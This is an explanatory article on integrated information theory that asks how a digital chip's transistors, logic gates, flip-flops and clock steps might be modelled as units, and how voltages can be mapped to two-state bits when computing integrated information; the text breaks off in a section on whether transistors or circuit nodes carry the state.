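# Modelling transistors and clocked circuits as units in integrated information theory

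## What integrated information theory needs to know about a chip

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts, as one whole, constrain their own past and future states. The theory's mathematical procedure applies in principle to any system of interacting parts, including a computer chip. The procedure starts from a list of the parts and a table of how they change state. To make this table for a chip, one must first decide what its parts are, which of their physical conditions count as states, and how much time separates one state from the next.

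### The theory and its object

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the version now in use, which later papers have amended. They start from experience and list properties that they take every experience to have: it exists for its subject, it is specific, it is one whole, it has definite borders and it has a structure. They then turn each property into a requirement on a physical system. IIT uses "physical" in a narrow sense, for anything that can both affect something and be affected by something, an ability called cause–effect power. According to the theory, a set of parts that meets every requirement is conscious, and the pattern of causes and effects within it explains what its experience is like. Albantakis and colleagues allow that the list of properties, or the step from experience to physical systems, could turn out to be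 unsound.

None of the requirements involves neurons. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a silicon brain with a causal structure very close to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as a human being. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI systems, gives the general rule that two systems with the same cause–effect structure have the same experience, even if they are made of different materials.

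Under IIT, a device's behaviour is a poor guide to how conscious it is. Albantakis and colleagues describe three networks that could each control a tollbooth, opening the barrier after eight coins. Each network has three two-state units. All three networks give the same output for the same input and run through the same cycle of eight overall states, but their units are connected differently. One network forms a single whole with a total of 21.01 ibits, the theory's unit of information, summed over its cause–effect structure. Another also forms a single whole but has a total of only 3.64 ibits. The third divides into three separate units. If this total is the quantity of consciousness, as IIT holds, the three devices differ in how conscious they are even though they behave identically.

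On this view, a program is something the machine does. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that simulating a brain does not produce the brain's experience, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. The computer itself is as real as a brain, so IIT assesses the computer. Software still matters a little, because IIT assesses a system in a particular state, and a running program affects the state of the memory and registers. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple computer that simulates another system exactly, and concluded that the two can match in function without matching in experience. The opposing view, computational functionalism, holds that performing the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

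### Units, updates and the table

A unit is an element of the modelled system that an experimenter could set to a state and observe. In *Glossary of IIT Terms*, Grasso, Juel and colleagues (2024) give neurons, the molecules of a neuron and whole areas of cortex as possible units of a brain. In current IIT, a unit of any size has exactly two states, 0 and 1. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) defend this for micro units, the finest units that anyone can manipulate and observe. They argue that a third state would need some inner mechanism to distinguish it from the other two, so the unit would have finer parts after all. Coarser units, called macro units, must satisfy further conditions.

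An update is one step of the model, in which every unit takes its next state. The transition probability matrix (TPM) is a table of these updates, with one row for each joint state of the units. Each row gives the probability of each possible next state.

To find these probabilities by intervention, an experimenter forces the units into a row's starting state, records their state after one update, and repeats. Watching the system run is not enough. Two units that both copy a third will always agree, and an observer could mistake this for influence, even though forcing one to change would not affect the other. Watching also misses states that never occur in normal operation, and the TPM needs rows for those too.

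In *Intrinsic units* there is an example with two units, A and B, each of which tends to switch on only if both are already on. The TPM has four rows:

| State imposed on A and B | Chance that A is 1 next | Chance that B is 1 next |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The probability of a joint next state is the product of the units' individual probabilities. If both units are at 0, for instance, they both stay at 0 with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. We can multiply because IIT assumes that, given the present state of the whole, the units take their next states independently of one another. Physically, this requires that no unit act on another within a single update. Each added unit doubles the number of rows in the table, so ten units need 1,024 rows and thirty need more than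 a billion.

### Integrated information and complexes

The procedure uses the TPM to calculate the system integrated information, written φs. This measures how much a set of units in a given state constrains its own causes and effects as a whole, beyond what its parts do when cut apart. The analyst picks a candidate set, and all other units in the model become background units. To calculate effects, the procedure holds the background units in their present state. To calculate causes, it infers from the present state which earlier states the background units are likely to have had. The background units provide context, but their own influence does not count towards φs.

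Cutting a connection means replacing the receiving unit's input from the sending unit with a coin toss and measuring how much the probabilities change. When A and B in the table are both 1, A has a 0.95 chance of being 1 next. Cutting the connection from B to A lowers that chance to 0.50, the average of the two rows in which A is 1. When both units are 0, the same cut lowers A's chance of staying at 0 only from 0.95 to 0.945, and Marshall and colleagues report a φs of just 0.005 for the pair in that state. The same hardware can therefore have a different φs from one moment to the next. A set can be cut into parts in many ways, and φs depends on the cut that makes the least difference, after an adjustment for the number of connections it could sever.

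φs is therefore zero for any system whose influences run one way only. If A affects B but B never affects A, cutting the connection from B to A means replacing B's state with a coin toss wherever A might respond to it. A never responded to it, so every probability stays the same. In a system with any number of units, φs is zero unless a path of connections leads from every unit to every other unit, because otherwise some cut removes no actual influence. The tollbooth network that split into three tiny complexes is an example, since its unit A sends signals to B and C and gets none back. The three complexes remained because a single unit that acts on itself can still have a positive φs. Albantakis and colleagues add that a feed-forward system, one without loops, can reproduce the input–output behaviour of any discrete system that has them, so if they are right about φs, an unconscious system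 can reproduce any behaviour of a conscious one.

In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) revise φs in a way that matters particularly for digital hardware. They argue that a system must have a range of alternative states available to it, and that a fully deterministic system has none. They therefore cap φs at the negative logarithm of the probability of the system's selected cause or effect, so the cap is zero when that probability is 1. A single unit that keeps its state with probability *p* has its highest φs, 0.427, when *p* is about 0.744, and a φs of zero when *p* is 1. The tollbooth networks are all deterministic, so the new formula gives each of them, taken as a whole, a φs of zero. Ideal logic gates are also deterministic, so a model made entirely of them and analysed gate by gate would have a φs of zero however it was wired. Any positive φs would have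 to come from noise in the hardware or from uncertainty introduced by grouping fine units into coarse ones.

Overlapping sets of units can all have positive φs, but under IIT's exclusion requirement, only the set with a higher φs than any set overlapping it counts. Such a set is called a complex, and it is the theory's candidate for a conscious entity. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, one pair of units has a φs of 0.17, a member of that pair has a φs of 0.04 alone, and all three units together have a φs of 0.13. The pair is a complex, so the three-unit set that overlaps it is not a conscious entity under IIT, even though it is integrated. The search for the next complex then continues among the units outside the pair.

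### From transistor to chip

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage at its control terminal determines how easily current flows between two other terminals. Nearly all chips today use two kinds of transistor, one that conducts when the control voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. Wires connect the transistors, and a stretch of wire with a single voltage is called a node.

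A gate is a small group of transistors whose output voltage is a logical function of its input voltages. The simplest gate, the inverter, has two transistors. When the input is high, one transistor connects the output to ground, making it low. When the input is low, the other connects the output to the power supply, making it high. A NAND gate has four transistors, and its output is low only if both inputs are high. NAND gates alone can implement any logical function. By convention, one voltage level stands for 0 and another for 1. CSJMU's *Computer Organization Lecture Notes* (2022) call the two-level convention nearly universal and mention one exception, an Intel memory device that uses four levels.

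A chain of gates only passes signals forward, so to store information a circuit needs a loop or another way to hold a charge. Two inverters that feed each other will hold either of two patterns, with one output high and the other low, while the power is on. A flip-flop typically uses such loops to store one bit, which changes only at a clock edge. A register is a row of flip-flops, often 32 or 64 of them, that holds one number. A processor chip consists of registers, larger blocks of memory and the gates that compute the next contents of the registers from the present ones.

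The clock is a voltage that swings between low and high at a regular rate, a few billion times a second in current processors. Each swing is called an edge. After each edge, the new bits travel out of the registers and through the gates, whose outputs change at slightly different moments and then settle. The flip-flops capture the settled values at the next edge, so an engineer can ignore the unsettled interval and describe the circuit as bits changing in steps. This description, called the digital abstraction, leaves out exact voltages and timings.

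In a gate-level diagram, influence passes only forward through a block of gates between two registers, so the block's φs is zero by the one-way rule. Loops appear inside the flip-flops and wherever the result of a computation returns to the register that supplied its input. Modelling a whole flip-flop as one unit reduces its inner loop to that unit acting on itself, while modelling its gates separately gives a loop of several units.

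### One chip, many tables

The digital abstraction seems to suit IIT because it has two-state elements, discrete steps and known rules. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues consider the TPM no major obstacle for artificial systems, since it follows from the system's architecture and update rules. That is true of a logic diagram. But voltages in a physical chip vary continuously in continuous time, and someone has to turn them into units and updates before there are any rules from which to derive a TPM.

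Even for a very small circuit, the transition probability matrix (TPM) depends on the choice of units and update interval. Suppose a flip-flop's output runs through an inverter back to its own input, so that the stored bit flips at the active clock edge in each cycle. If the flip-flop is the only unit and the update is one clock cycle, the TPM has two rows, in which 0 leads to 1 and 1 leads to 0. With an update of two cycles, each state leads to itself. With an update of a hundredth of a cycle, the bit almost always stays the same and flips only if an active clock edge falls within that interval, so the model must also include the clock. Counting the inverter as a second unit gives four rows. A common flip-flop design has about twenty transistors and the inverter has two more, so a model with one unit per transistor has about 22 units and over four million rows, even without the clock. These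 tables are derived from the theory's definitions, not taken from a published analysis.

Grasso and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst stipulates the size of the units, their states and the length of an update, and should revise these assumptions as knowledge of the system grows. For a chip the stipulations come to three choices:

- **States.** Which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, and what to do with the voltages in between.
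- **Step.** Whether an update lasts a clock cycle, the delay of one gate or some shorter time.
- **Level.** Whether the units are transistors, gates, flip-flops, registers or something larger still.

IIT's exclusion requirement applies to units and updates as well as to borders, so the right grain, meaning how finely units and updates are divided, is the one at which φs is highest, provided that the units qualify. But the search has to start from a table of micro units, and Albantakis and colleagues concede that in practice a causal model will be neither complete nor at the finest grain. Judgments about computers have tended to assume a grain. Tononi and Koch suspected in 2014 that a computer would break down into many small complexes at the time scale of its clock, because each element of a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. That estimate already relies on a level at which to count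 connections and a time step at which to look for complexes. The assumption matters because Marshall and colleagues hold in *Intrinsic units* that the TPM of the micro units is the physical system itself, not merely a description of it. On their view, at most one of the tables for the flip-flop and inverter can be the basic one, and any coarser table is admissible only if its units meet the theory's conditions on macro units.

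## The rules for what may count as one unit

An analyst can shrink a table by treating several units as one. The table then omits whatever happens inside the group, so a careless grouping can make a system look more unified than it is. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues set out which groupings IIT permits. They define a complex's real units, which they call its intrinsic units, as those at the grain that gives the complex the highest φs. The units of one complex may differ in grain, so it can combine micro units with macro units of several sizes.

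### Why every unit has two states

Marshall and colleagues describe the two states of a micro unit as "this way" and "not this way", so one state is simply the absence of the other. They limit micro units to two states because they argue that a third would require finer parts, and because a unit that could have any number of states could contain any amount of hidden causal power. In the first argument, they assume without separate proof that a thing needs inner parts to distinguish three states but not two. They treat two states as the minimum for having a cause and an effect at all.

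A macro unit does have finer parts, so limiting its states needs a different argument. Two micro units have four joint states between them, and a macro unit that kept all four would just be the two micro units under a new name. But φs depends on cutting the connections between units, and no cut between macro units could sever the connection between those two parts. Their interaction would add to the φs of the coarse system without being tested by a cut. Marshall and colleagues conclude that allowing extra states would attribute to the coarse grain causal power that belongs to the fine one.

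Under this limit, if neurons are the intrinsic units of a brain, a neuron can fire faster or at a slightly different moment and still be in the same macro state. According to Marshall and colleagues, such a change can affect the rest of the brain but not what the person experiences. An experimenter explaining how the brain works may still distinguish as many states as are useful.

### What defines a macro unit

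A macro unit has four ingredients:

- a set of micro units, which are its parts
- an update length τ, the number of micro updates in one update of the macro unit
- a mapping g, which assigns 0 or 1 to every possible sequence of the parts' joint states over τ micro updates
- a share of the background units

The mapping can depend on the whole sequence of states over the last τ micro updates, not only the final state, and different parts can matter at different moments. This window moves forward with each micro update, so the macro state can change at any of them.

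The background share matters only when τ is greater than 1. A signal has no time to pass through a third unit within a single micro update, but over several updates a background unit can carry a signal from one macro unit to another. IIT therefore assigns each such background unit to one macro unit, using the assignment that gives the complex the highest φs.

A macro unit can also have smaller macro units as its parts, which Marshall and colleagues call meso units. In one of their illustrations, a meso update lasts four micro updates and a macro update lasts two meso updates, or eight micro updates.

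The number of possible mappings follows from the definition. Over τ updates, *n* parts can go through 2^(τ·*n*) different sequences. A mapping assigns 0 or 1 to each sequence, which gives 2^(2^(τ·*n*)) mappings. Two of these send every sequence to the same state and so leave the unit with only one state. The total is therefore 2^(2^(τ·*n*)) − 2, which grows very quickly:

| Parts | Micro updates | Sequences | Possible mappings |
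|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 254 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 65,534 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 2 | 256 | about 10^77 |

For the flip-flop and inverter with 22 transistors, the number of mappings over a single update has more than 1.2 million digits. Building macro units in stages reduces the search. Four micro units have 65,534 direct mappings over one update. If they first form two pairs, each pair has 14 mappings and the macro unit made from the pairs has another 14, which gives 2,744 combinations.

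In a mapping called coarse-graining, the macro state depends only on how many parts are at 1. Black-boxing is a mapping that uses only the states of chosen output parts at a chosen moment. Of the 14 mappings for two parts, six are coarse-grainings, four are black-boxings that depend on only one part, and four are neither.

### The conditions on the parts

The parts of a macro unit must together have a φs above zero. They must also be "maximally irreducible within", which means their φs must be higher than that of any other valid system made from the same parts and background share, with updates no longer than the macro unit's own. Micro units are exempt from this test because each counts as a possible unit from the start.

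Marshall and colleagues illustrate the test with four units at the corners of a square, all currently at 0. They ask whether two vertical neighbours can form a macro unit. Each unit has a 0.05 chance of being at 1 at the next step if all its inputs are 0. The chance rises by 0.05 if the unit itself is at 1 and by 0.6 if its horizontal neighbour is at 1.

| Effect of a vertical neighbour at 1 | φs of one unit alone | φs of a vertical pair | Can the pair be a unit? |
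|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.024 | 0 | no |
| adds 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.005 | no |
| adds 0.25 | lower than the pair's | higher than a single unit's | yes |

With no vertical connection, the members of a pair do not interact, so the pair's φs is zero and it cannot count as a unit. A very weak connection raises the pair's φs above zero, but each member's own φs is still higher. The pair can be a unit only when the connection is strong, and the two resulting macro units may or may not form a complex.

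A macro unit does not need a higher φs than the larger systems that contain it. If it did, it would be a complex in its own right, and no larger complex could include it, because complexes cannot overlap. IIT maximises the φs of the complex, so the best borders for a unit are the ones that give the complex the highest φs.

The remaining conditions prevent double counting. Within one system, a micro unit may not be part of two macro units, belong to the background shares of two macro units, or be part of one macro unit while relaying signals for another. Separate complexes, however, may use the same background units, and one complex may serve as background for another.

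The definition looks circular because a unit's validity depends on which systems inside it are valid, and those systems are themselves made of valid units. Marshall and colleagues resolve this by starting with the micro units, finding the sets that meet the definition, treating those sets as possible parts of larger units, and repeating until nothing new appears. In principle, the highest φs then determines every choice, including the mapping. In practice, Marshall and colleagues say, their principles can at most guide a search that relies on many assumptions and approximations.

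### From the micro table to the macro table

The obvious way to make a macro table is to run the micro table forward for τ updates and translate the result with g. This can count the same influence twice. Suppose that macro unit J₁ affects J₃ only through the parts of J₂, and that the signal makes the whole journey within one macro update. A plain translation would show J₁ affecting J₃ directly, even though J₂'s parts did some of the work. Marshall and colleagues avoid this with a procedure of four steps:

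1. For each macro unit J, the analyst makes a modified micro table for predicting J alone. J's own parts keep all their inputs. The parts of other macro units get random inputs, as do background units that belong to no share. A background unit in the share of macro unit K keeps its inputs from K's parts and from the rest of K's share, and gets random inputs from everywhere else.
2. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of successive micro updates to find the probability of each sequence of τ micro states from each starting state.
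3. The analyst averages over the possible starting states of the background, as for a system of micro units. The background then keeps changing during the sequence, so it can relay signals.
4. For each macro unit, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all sequences that g maps to 1. This gives the unit's chance of being 1 next from each micro state, and averaging over the micro states behind a macro state gives a row of the macro table. Joint probabilities are again products of the units' individual probabilities.

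For a system of micro units, only the third step changes anything. When τ is greater than 1, the first step means that, while the analyst is predicting J, the parts of the other macro units start in their real states but behave randomly after the first micro update. Their real states can therefore influence J only through signals that leave them in that first update. These signals may then travel on through J's own parts or through the sender's background share.

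The fourth step also defines what it means to impose a macro state. The experimenter imposes every micro sequence that g maps to that state, each equally often. Suppose a macro unit with two parts is at 1 only when both parts are at 1. Its state 0 covers the other three joint states of the parts, and each of them gets a third of the trials for state 0. The macro table gives the macro states equal weight, so the joint state with both parts at 1 has a weight of one half, compared with a quarter in the micro table. Hoel (2016), in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, a dissertation on these methods, explains that this reweighting is what allows a macro table to score higher than the micro table beneath it. The weights do not depend on how often a chip goes through each sequence in normal operation, and sequences that never occur still count.

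### Examples in which grouping raises φs

Marshall and colleagues' smallest example is the pair of noisy AND units, A and B, from the four-row TPM above. When both are at 0, each unit alone has a φs of zero, less than the pair's 0.005, so the pair can form a macro unit. The best of the 14 mappings puts the macro unit at 1 only when A and B are both at 1. From 0, the macro unit moves to 1 with a probability of about 0.003, the average for the three joint states that map to 0 (0.0025, 0.003 and 0.003). From 1, it stays at 1 with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. It is therefore very likely to keep its state, and its φs is 0.788.

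One example of coarse-graining has four units in two pairs, all currently at 0. Each unit has a baseline probability of 0.05 of being at 1 at the next step. That probability rises by 0.01 if the unit itself is at 1, by 0.1 if the other unit in its pair is at 1, and by 0.8 if both units in the other pair are at 1. Each pair has a φs of 0.044 and each unit alone has 0.004, so the pairs qualify as macro units. All four units together are integrated, with a φs of 0.020, but they cannot form one macro unit because each pair has a higher φs. If each pair counts as 1 only when both its units are at 1, the two macro units roughly copy each other's states, and together they have a φs of 1.004. Grouping raises φs here because it merges several unlikely or interchangeable micro states into one macro state that the system reaches reliably.

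The black-boxing example has eight units in two mirrored halves, all in state 1. In the left half, A and B approximately copy G, a unit in the right half. C tends to switch on if A or B is on. D responds to A, B and C and weakly influences A and B in return. Each half has a φs of 0.030, higher than that of any smaller set inside it. The highest φs at the micro grain is 0.135, for a set of four units, two from each half. This does not disqualify the halves, since neither contains that set. Marshall and colleagues turn each half into a macro unit whose state depends only on its output unit, C or G, over two micro updates. The two macro units have a φs of 1.118. Without D's feedback, no path would lead from C or D back to A or B, and the half would have a φs of zero.

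In the last two examples, Marshall and colleagues did not try every mapping, so another mapping may give a higher φs. They also used the 2023 formula for φs, without the cap that Mayner and colleagues added. Mayner and colleagues keep the four steps, so the first two examples can be recalculated with their cap. The last two columns below show the results of that calculation, which are not from a published paper.

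| Example | Best φs of micro units | φs of macro units, as published | With the cap, same mapping | With the cap, macro unit at 1 if either part is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy AND units | 0.005 | 0.788 | 0.004 | 0.148 |
| Two pairs of units | 0.044 | 1.004 | 0.020 | 0.207 |

With the published mappings, the macro units are now so predictable that the cap lowers their φs below that of the micro units. With a different mapping, the macro units again have the higher φs, but by a much smaller margin. Grouping still has an advantage under the new formula in both cases, but the unit with the highest φs is defined differently.

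The cap also undermines Marshall and colleagues' claim that a longer update can never raise the φs of a single micro unit. They argue that noise accumulates over successive updates, which is right for the 2023 formula, where noise only lowers φs. With the cap, a unit that keeps its state with a probability of 0.95 has a φs of 0.074 over one update. Over seven updates, its chance of ending in the state it started from falls to about 0.74, but its φs rises to about 0.42. This is also a calculation from the published formula, and it does not show whether the conditions on macro units would allow the longer update.

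### How the rules changed between 2013 and 2026

Hoel's dissertation includes a 2013 paper with Albantakis and Tononi that compared grains using effective information rather than integrated information. Effective information measures how much setting a system's present state changes the probabilities of its next state, averaged over all present states. One network had two pairs of noisy AND gates, with each gate reading both gates of the other pair. Treating each pair as one element raised effective information from 1.15 to 1.55 bits. About 91% of the gain in effectiveness came from reducing noise. The result depends heavily on the mapping. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a 2024 survey, compares two groupings of a four-unit network, one of which raises effective information from 1.15 to 1.55 while the other lowers it to 0.18.

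The 2013 rules were looser than the 2026 rules about states and connections. A group of model neurons could be in one of three states (inhibited, receptive or bursting). The members of a group did not have to interact. They did not interact in the four-gate network, so neither pair could be a unit under the 2026 rules. The 2013 rules were stricter in one respect, because a mapping could not depend on which member of a group was in which state. This excluded black-boxing.

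*Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016), by Hoel, Albantakis, Marshall and Tononi, extended the comparison to integrated information. It used an older measure, Φ, which compares a system's whole structure of causes and effects before and after a cut, and whose values are not comparable with those of φs. In the manuscript that Hoel's dissertation reproduces, the four-gate network has a Φ of 0.11 at the micro grain and 0.6 when grouped into pairs. *Emergence (coarse-graining and blackboxing)*, part of the documentation for PyPhi, the software that performs these calculations, gives the values as 0.113889 and 0.597212. The manuscript restricts macro elements to two states "for simplicity", so the limit was still a convenience. To test whether the grouped system was a whole, Hoel and colleagues cut connections between micro elements. The cut that made the least difference separated B and C from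 A and D, splitting both pairs.

Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi later argued in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2018) that averaging is wrong for things like neurons or electronic modules, whose parts do different jobs. They instead used black boxes, each defined by its inputs and a single output element, with everything else hidden. All the parts of a box had to contribute to its output, and two boxes could not share a part. They pointed out that if boxes could overlap, any open physical system could be said to carry out any computation.

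One example resembles a digital circuit with delays. It has three XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and six COPY elements that carry the signals between gates. These nine elements have a Φ of 0.25. They can be grouped into three boxes, each containing one XOR gate and the two COPY elements that feed it, and each covering two micro updates. The three boxes together have a Φ of 1.875. The COPY elements are bottlenecks with one input and one output each, and hiding them inside the boxes leaves three gates that all constrain one another.

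Φ does not always rise as the grain becomes coarser. In a larger example, a system of 55 NOR gates, each of which outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 0, has a Φ of 0.453. Grouping the gates into 20 AND and OR elements lowers Φ to 0.080, while grouping them into five majority elements, which switch on when most of their inputs are on, raises it to 2.333. Most other groupings have a Φ of zero because their elements do not all affect one another over any common time step. Even small systems can require testing many candidates. In the 2018 study's model of the yeast cell cycle, there are 4,140 ways to group eight elements. Combined with the choice of outputs and three time steps, these gave 124,176 macro systems to test, of which about 0.22% had a Φ above zero in a typical state.

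The 2018 rules did not require a black box itself to be irreducible. Its parts could form a one-way chain from input to output, as long as they all contributed. The test of the whole system guarded against arbitrary groupings, because it still cut connections between micro elements, including those inside a box. If some parts were causally separate from the rest, a cut between them would change nothing and Φ would be zero.

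In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues reject this arrangement as inconsistent. They argue that if a system consists of macro units from its own point of view, the insides of those units do not exist for it, so a test of its unity should cut only between macro units. But such a test cannot detect a unit made of unrelated parts, so each unit needs its own test. Albantakis and colleagues had begun revising the framework in 2023 in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which defined a macro unit as a set of micro units with a mapping. *Intrinsic units* added the current tests of the units themselves in 2026.

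The new rule excludes some of the theory's earlier examples. In the XOR network, each box has two COPY elements that feed a gate, and nothing inside the box feeds back to them. The box's parts have a φs of zero, so the box cannot be a unit.

In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) simulated an agent built from 72 logic gates to catch or avoid falling blocks. They grouped most of the gates into five black boxes of 10 to 17 gates, with one macro update for every four micro updates, and found a higher Φ for the boxes than for the gates. Three of the boxes are connected to one another in every direction and form the agent's integrated core. Signals run only forward inside each of those three, so none of them could be a unit under the 2026 rules either. These conclusions about the XOR boxes and the agent follow from the published conditions, not from a published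 reanalysis.

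## Turning a transistor's voltage into two states

IIT's mapping from micro units to macro units takes 0s and 1s as its input, so modelling a chip first requires a mapping from voltages to bits. Findlay and colleagues start their analysis of a computer with units that are already Boolean (0 or 1), so they assume this step has been done. *The Digital Abstraction*, a set of engineering lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, states that the world is not inherently digital and that engineers make circuits behave as if it were. A table of bits is a fair summary of the hardware only to the extent that the circuits behave digitally.

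### The transistor and the inverter

The transistors in nearly all current chips are field-effect transistors. Their control terminal is called the gate, which is different from a logic gate, and the other two terminals are the source and the drain. MIT OpenCourseWare's *CMOS Technology* (2017) explains the n-channel type. A very thin insulating layer separates the gate terminal from the silicon below, and the terminal and the silicon form a capacitor, which stores charge. A positive voltage on the gate terminal attracts electrons to the surface of the silicon. At a threshold voltage of about 0.5 V above the source, enough electrons gather to form a conducting channel between source and drain. Raising the voltage further thickens the channel and lowers its resistance, and dropping it below the threshold makes the channel disappear.

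The change is steep but not abrupt. At room temperature, the current below the threshold falls by a factor of ten for every 60 to 100 mV drop in gate voltage. At 100 mV per factor of ten, a transistor with a threshold of 0.5 V and its gate at zero still passes a hundred-thousandth of the current it passes at the threshold. This leakage is too small to matter in most logic, so engineers usually treat the transistor as a switch.

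The other type, the p-channel transistor, conducts when the voltage at its gate terminal is well below the voltage at its source. CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, combines the two types. In an inverter, the input connects to both gate terminals, and the n-channel transistor is on the ground side.

An inverter's transfer curve plots its output voltage as the input rises slowly from ground to the supply voltage. At first only the p-channel transistor conducts, so the output stays near the supply voltage. Near the middle, both transistors can conduct, and a small change in the input shifts the balance between them, so the output drops steeply. After that only the n-channel transistor conducts, and the output stays close to ground. The steepness of the curve, called the gain, is the change in output divided by the change in input, ignoring the sign.

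### How a gate restores a weak signal

Without such a curve, errors accumulate. An MIT OpenCourseWare example sends an image, encoded as voltages between 0 and 1 V, through a chain of blocks that either copy a voltage *V* or replace it with 1 − *V*. Each block adds a small error. Since every voltage stands for some shade of grey, later blocks cannot separate the error from the picture, and the image becomes more blurred with every block.

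An inverter whose curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends removes errors instead. The table below uses an invented curve of that shape, with a 1 V supply. The output in volts is 1/(1 + e^(20(*V* − 0.5))), where *V* is the input in volts. The gain is 5 in the middle and close to zero at the ends.

| First input (V) | After one inverter | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
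| 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.982 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.45 | 0.731 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.49 | 0.550 | 0.270 | 0.990 | 0.000 |

The steep part of an inverter's input-output curve pushes voltages away from the middle, and the flat parts bring voltages near each end closer together. For example, one inverter reduces the 300 mV difference between inputs of 0.00 V and 0.30 V to 18 mV, and a second reduces it to 0.02 mV.

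Restoration needs both the flat and steep parts of the curve. If the curve were a straight line with a gain of one, repeated inversion would switch a 0.45 V input between 0.55 V and 0.45 V forever, and any added noise would remain. A gain above one near the ends would amplify small disturbances of a good signal. *Restoring Logic*, a lecture slide from MIT CSAIL, therefore lists gain and nonlinearity as the two requirements. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, place the usual boundary between the flat and steep parts where the slope is −1. The invented curve has this slope at inputs of 0.36 V and 0.64 V.

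### Logic levels and noise margins

No two gates have exactly the same curve, so the manufacturer of a family of chips guarantees four voltages that every gate in the family will respect. Shelton (2015) lists them for several families, including the original 5-volt series of transistor–transistor logic (TTL):

| Level | Voltage | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Output low | 0.4 V | the highest output for a 0 |
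| Input low | 0.8 V | the highest input that is sure to work as a 0 |
| Input high | 2.0 V | the lowest input that is sure to work as a 1 |
| Output high | 2.4 V | the lowest output for a 1 |

The noise margin is the gap between an output level and the matching input level. It is 0.4 V for both a 0 (0.8 − 0.4) and a 1 (2.4 − 2.0). A wire that leaves one gate at 0.4 V can therefore pick up 0.4 V of noise and still count as a 0 at the next gate. The original TTL chips used bipolar transistors, an older type, but Learnabout Electronics gives the same high levels and margin for 74HCT, a later family of chips that use field-effect transistors.

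These four numbers constrain the shape of the transfer curve. An inverter in this family must output at least 2.4 V when its input is 0.8 V, and at most 0.4 V when its input is 2.0 V. The output therefore falls by at least 2.0 V while the input rises by 1.2 V, so the average gain over that range is at least 1.67. Inputs from 2.0 V to 5 V must all give outputs within 0.4 V of ground, so the curve there is nearly flat.

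The voltages between 0.8 V and 2.0 V form the forbidden band. "Forbidden" means that engineers must not rely on a gate's response to these voltages, although a wire passes through the band every time it changes from 0 to 1 or back. LibreTexts' *Logic Signal Voltage Levels* explains that a TTL gate has no certain response to such an input and that no manufacturer would guarantee one.

Shelton's table includes a high-speed CMOS family, also on 5 V, with different levels (0.1, 1.0, 3.5 and 4.9 V) and much wider margins. Texas Instruments' *Comparison of Switching Standards* (2015) covers supplies from 5 V down to 0.8 V and gives an approximate switching threshold for each, separately from the guaranteed levels. A guaranteed level has to hold for every chip in the family, while the threshold is roughly where a gate actually switches.

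### How large thermal noise is

Heat keeps the electrons in a wire moving at random, so the voltage of a node fluctuates even when nothing is switching. The size of the fluctuation depends on the node's capacitance *C*, the charge it takes to raise the node by one volt. A voltage *V* on the node stores an energy of ½*CV*². At temperature *T*, thermal motion gives this energy an average of ½*kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the typical fluctuation is √(*kT*/*C*). The circuit's resistance does not affect the size of the fluctuation, because a higher resistance makes the noise stronger at each frequency but confines it to a narrower range.

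At room temperature, the voltage on a node of 1 femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads), a plausible size inside a chip, fluctuates by about 2 mV. On a node with a tenth of that capacitance, it fluctuates by about 6 mV. The noise margins of the invented 1 V curve, measured from the points where its slope is −1, are about 0.30 V, or 150 times the fluctuation on the larger node. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that the voltage is that far from its mean at a given moment is below 1 in 10^4,800.

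Other disturbances are usually far larger. UMBC lists currents in the power and ground lines, coupling between neighbouring wires, ringing and temperature differences between components. The 2 mV of thermal noise still limits how long a circuit can retain an exact voltage. After two inverters in the table above, the original 300 mV difference has shrunk to a hundredth of the thermal noise, and no later gate could respond to it reliably.

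Thermal noise can also be useful. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Non-Linear Electronic Circuits* (2020), a study of computing at energies close to *kT*, contains a design for a probabilistic bit built entirely in CMOS. The device works as a faulty memory with an adjustable bias and error rate. A transition probability of 0.7 in its TPM would describe the hardware itself, whereas in an ordinary logic circuit such a figure is more likely to come from how the modeller turned voltages into bits.

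### Whether the transistor or the node carries the state

A modeller could assign 0 or 1 to a transistor, depending on whether it conducts, or to a circuit node, depending on whether its voltage is high or low.

A transistor is a distinct object with clear borders, and a wire has only the voltage that transistors give it. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which examines IIT's rejection of functionalism, takes transistors to be the components that Tononi and Koch had in mind when they predicted a very low value for digital computers. *Integrated information theory*, an introductory article, instead gives logic gates as an example of elements.

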